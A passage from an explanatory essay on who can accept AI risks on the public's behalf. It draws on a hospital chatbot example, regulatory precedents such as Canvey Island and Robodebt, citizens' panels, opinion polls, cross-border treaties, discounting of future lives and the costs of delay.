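Patients who telephone the hospital are a good test of this. Many are elderly, and some have no smartphone. Suppose the hospital moves two of its eight telephone nurses to answer the chatbot's urgent messages, and the average telephone wait rises from 4 minutes to 10.

| | Chatbot users | Telephone patients |
|---|---|---|
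| Benefit | Advice at any hour, with fewer missed emergencies | None |
| Remaining risk | 2 missed in 200 emergencies | 4 missed in 200, as before, plus a longer wait |
| Control over the risk | Can telephone instead | Some can't use the chatbot, and nobody asked them about the change |

The hospital's ordinary safety case could still succeed, because its top claim covers only adults who write to the chatbot. But the ethics argument fails, because the telephone patients bear an extra risk and get nothing in return. The hospital could fix this by hiring four telephone nurses with the money the chatbot saves, so that callers wait less than they did before.

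The York researchers want representatives of the affected groups to help decide whether such an arrangement is fair. Whoever writes the argument may still leave out a group or choose representatives who are likely to agree. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that there are too few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues apply the approach to automated voice agents in healthcare, but there is little evidence yet that it makes systems fairer.

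### Who has spoken for exposed people?

Elected politicians can accept a risk on behalf of the people they represent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) derived its limit on the risk of large accidents from the case of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where some 30,000 people lived near oil, gas and chemical plants. Parliament discussed official reports on the danger, the plants became safer, and ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The residents could not veto that decision, but they gained some protection and knew which politicians were responsible for it.

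Politicians can also demand more safety than the level of risk seems to justify. After four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for a public consultation on licensing adventure centres. The consultation document pointed out that such deaths were rare and that Britain normally reserved licensing for activities such as running nuclear plants. The public wanted licences anyway, and the rules came into force in 1996.

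Licensing regulators hold hearings, but they don't have to follow the public's comments. In August 2023, after more than six hours of public comment, California's utilities regulator let two companies run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city and its fire department. That October, a car belonging to one of the companies, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The objectors had failed to prevent the expansion, but the state could stop Cruise quickly because the company needed a permit.

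Representatives have more influence when they help write the rules. At the time of HSE's 2001 guidance, committees that included employers, employees and scientists recommended limits on how much of each hazardous substance workers could breathe in. The public then commented on the proposals, and the resulting limits had legal force. Hollywood's screenwriters won a similar say over AI in 2023. After a 148-day strike, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI, and to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. The workers in both cases had unions, but most people exposed to AI risks don't.

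A citizens' panel can represent people who have no organisation. In 2016 South Australia's government asked about 350 randomly invited residents whether the state should store other countries' high-level nuclear waste. Two thirds rejected the plan under any circumstances, partly because Aboriginal landowners had not consented, and the government dropped it the following year.

In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers tried smaller panels on AI. After hearing from experts for several days, most of the 36 panel members preferred a more accurate medical system to one that could explain its decisions, but they wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator drew on the results in its guidance. A panel like this could tell a hospital what patients value, though its members can't consent for everyone else.

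Individuals can also object for themselves if they know a system affects them. Bogucka and colleagues cite research that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", so the hospital's notice should say that the chatbot misses "2 in every 200 emergencies". A notice also has to explain how to object and what happens after someone does.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a right of appeal can fail. From 2015 the government used automated calculations of welfare recipients' average income to claim debts from them. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly found the method unlawful. The government accepted those rulings for the people who had appealed, which kept the decisions out of the public record, but it continued using the method against everyone else until late 2019. It eventually repaid more than A$700 million. A successful appeal should therefore correct the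 person's case and trigger a review of the whole system.

Insurance can at least make money available before an accident. American nuclear operators must carry it, and since 1975 they have all had to contribute if one operator's accident costs more than its own cover. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. A shared fund for AI would give each company a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But the nuclear scheme caps the industry's liability, so the public would bear the losses from a very large accident. Being paid after an accident also doesn't give people a say in whether to take the risk.

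### What people tell pollsters

Few companies have asked the public how much AI risk to accept, but pollsters have. In the survey Noetel describes, 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

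These answers don't mean that Americans reject AI. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about half of Americans disagreed with the view that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and about 36% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it.

People agree more clearly on who should decide. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) presents a survey of 3,513 UK residents. More than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that 88% thought it important that officials can stop the use of a seriously harmful product, and that half felt decisions about AI did not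 represent their views. DIGIT reports that the public supported a right to appeal against AI-based decisions.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In the same American poll, support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the only alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

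Two Australian polls from 2026 differ almost as much. The Lowy Institute found that 64% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found 46%. Lowy's poll left almost nobody undecided, so its question may have pushed people to choose a side. Some pollsters also have a stake in the results. Noetel worked on the Australian survey and argues for AI-specific regulation, and the Safe AI Campaign is an advocacy group.

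Even a perfect poll couldn't authorise a company to impose a risk. The respondents haven't examined a particular system or heard the evidence against it, and nobody can hold them responsible for the result. A majority also can't give up a minority's protection. If 80% of voters approved of a welfare scoring system, the claimants it wrongly accused would still have good reason to complain. Polls are more useful to a regulator that is choosing a limit. The Australian survey suggests that a regulator that allowed a 1% risk of catastrophe would need to give the public a strong justification.

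### Borders, future people, competitors and delay

All these arrangements mainly serve people in one country, but an engineered pandemic would spread to others. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, offers a partial model. It requires governments to notify neighbouring countries about projects that could seriously harm their environment, and to let people there comment. In 2016 the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain should have done this for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station it had approved three years earlier. Britain later invited comments from its neighbours, but the project went ahead. A similar rule for AI would let people in other countries comment on a project but not block it.

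An international regulator could do more if governments trusted it. For now, people trust some of the likely candidates more than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Future people can't comment at all, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives them less weight. HSE's guidance discounts future safety benefits by an effective 1.5% a year. If that rate applied for a century, preventing a death in 100 years would count for

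1 ÷ 1.015¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.23

of preventing one today. HSE uses lower rates after the first 30 years, which reduces the problem, and it calls for stricter precautions where harm might be irreversible or affect later generations. Someone can also speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and the first one opposed a new motorway near Newport. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. The commissioner could only advise, and nobody can check with future people whether their spokesperson is right.

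Companies may reply that if the public refuses a risk, a competitor elsewhere will take it anyway. Even when this is true, and a refusal would remove only the risk that the company itself would add, it doesn't show that people have accepted that risk. They might prefer an agreement that binds everyone, and 55% of the American voters supported coordinating AI standards with allies, while 26% opposed it. Such agreements can work. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. An agreement on AI would be harder, because AI is worth more to its makers and violations may be harder to detect.

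Delay can also harm people. If the hospital tests its chatbot for another year, patients will spend that year relying on the telephone line, which misses more emergencies. The people at risk may also want less caution. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and by 1992 the agency had created a route for approving some drugs on early evidence. Those patients were accepting a risk mainly for themselves, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model accepts a risk on everyone's behalf.

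For advanced AI, the Australians' ten-year delay gives a rough idea of the trade. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, reducing its chance from 5% to 0.5% prevents

4.5% × 800 million = 36 million

expected deaths. To outweigh that, getting advanced AI ten years earlier would have to save more than 3.6 million lives a year, or about 6% of all deaths in the world. Some people expect AI to do that much for medicine, while others think it very unlikely. The calculation also assumes that the delay really would make AI safer. If developers in other countries kept building during those ten years, the public could lose the medical benefits and still face most of the risk.
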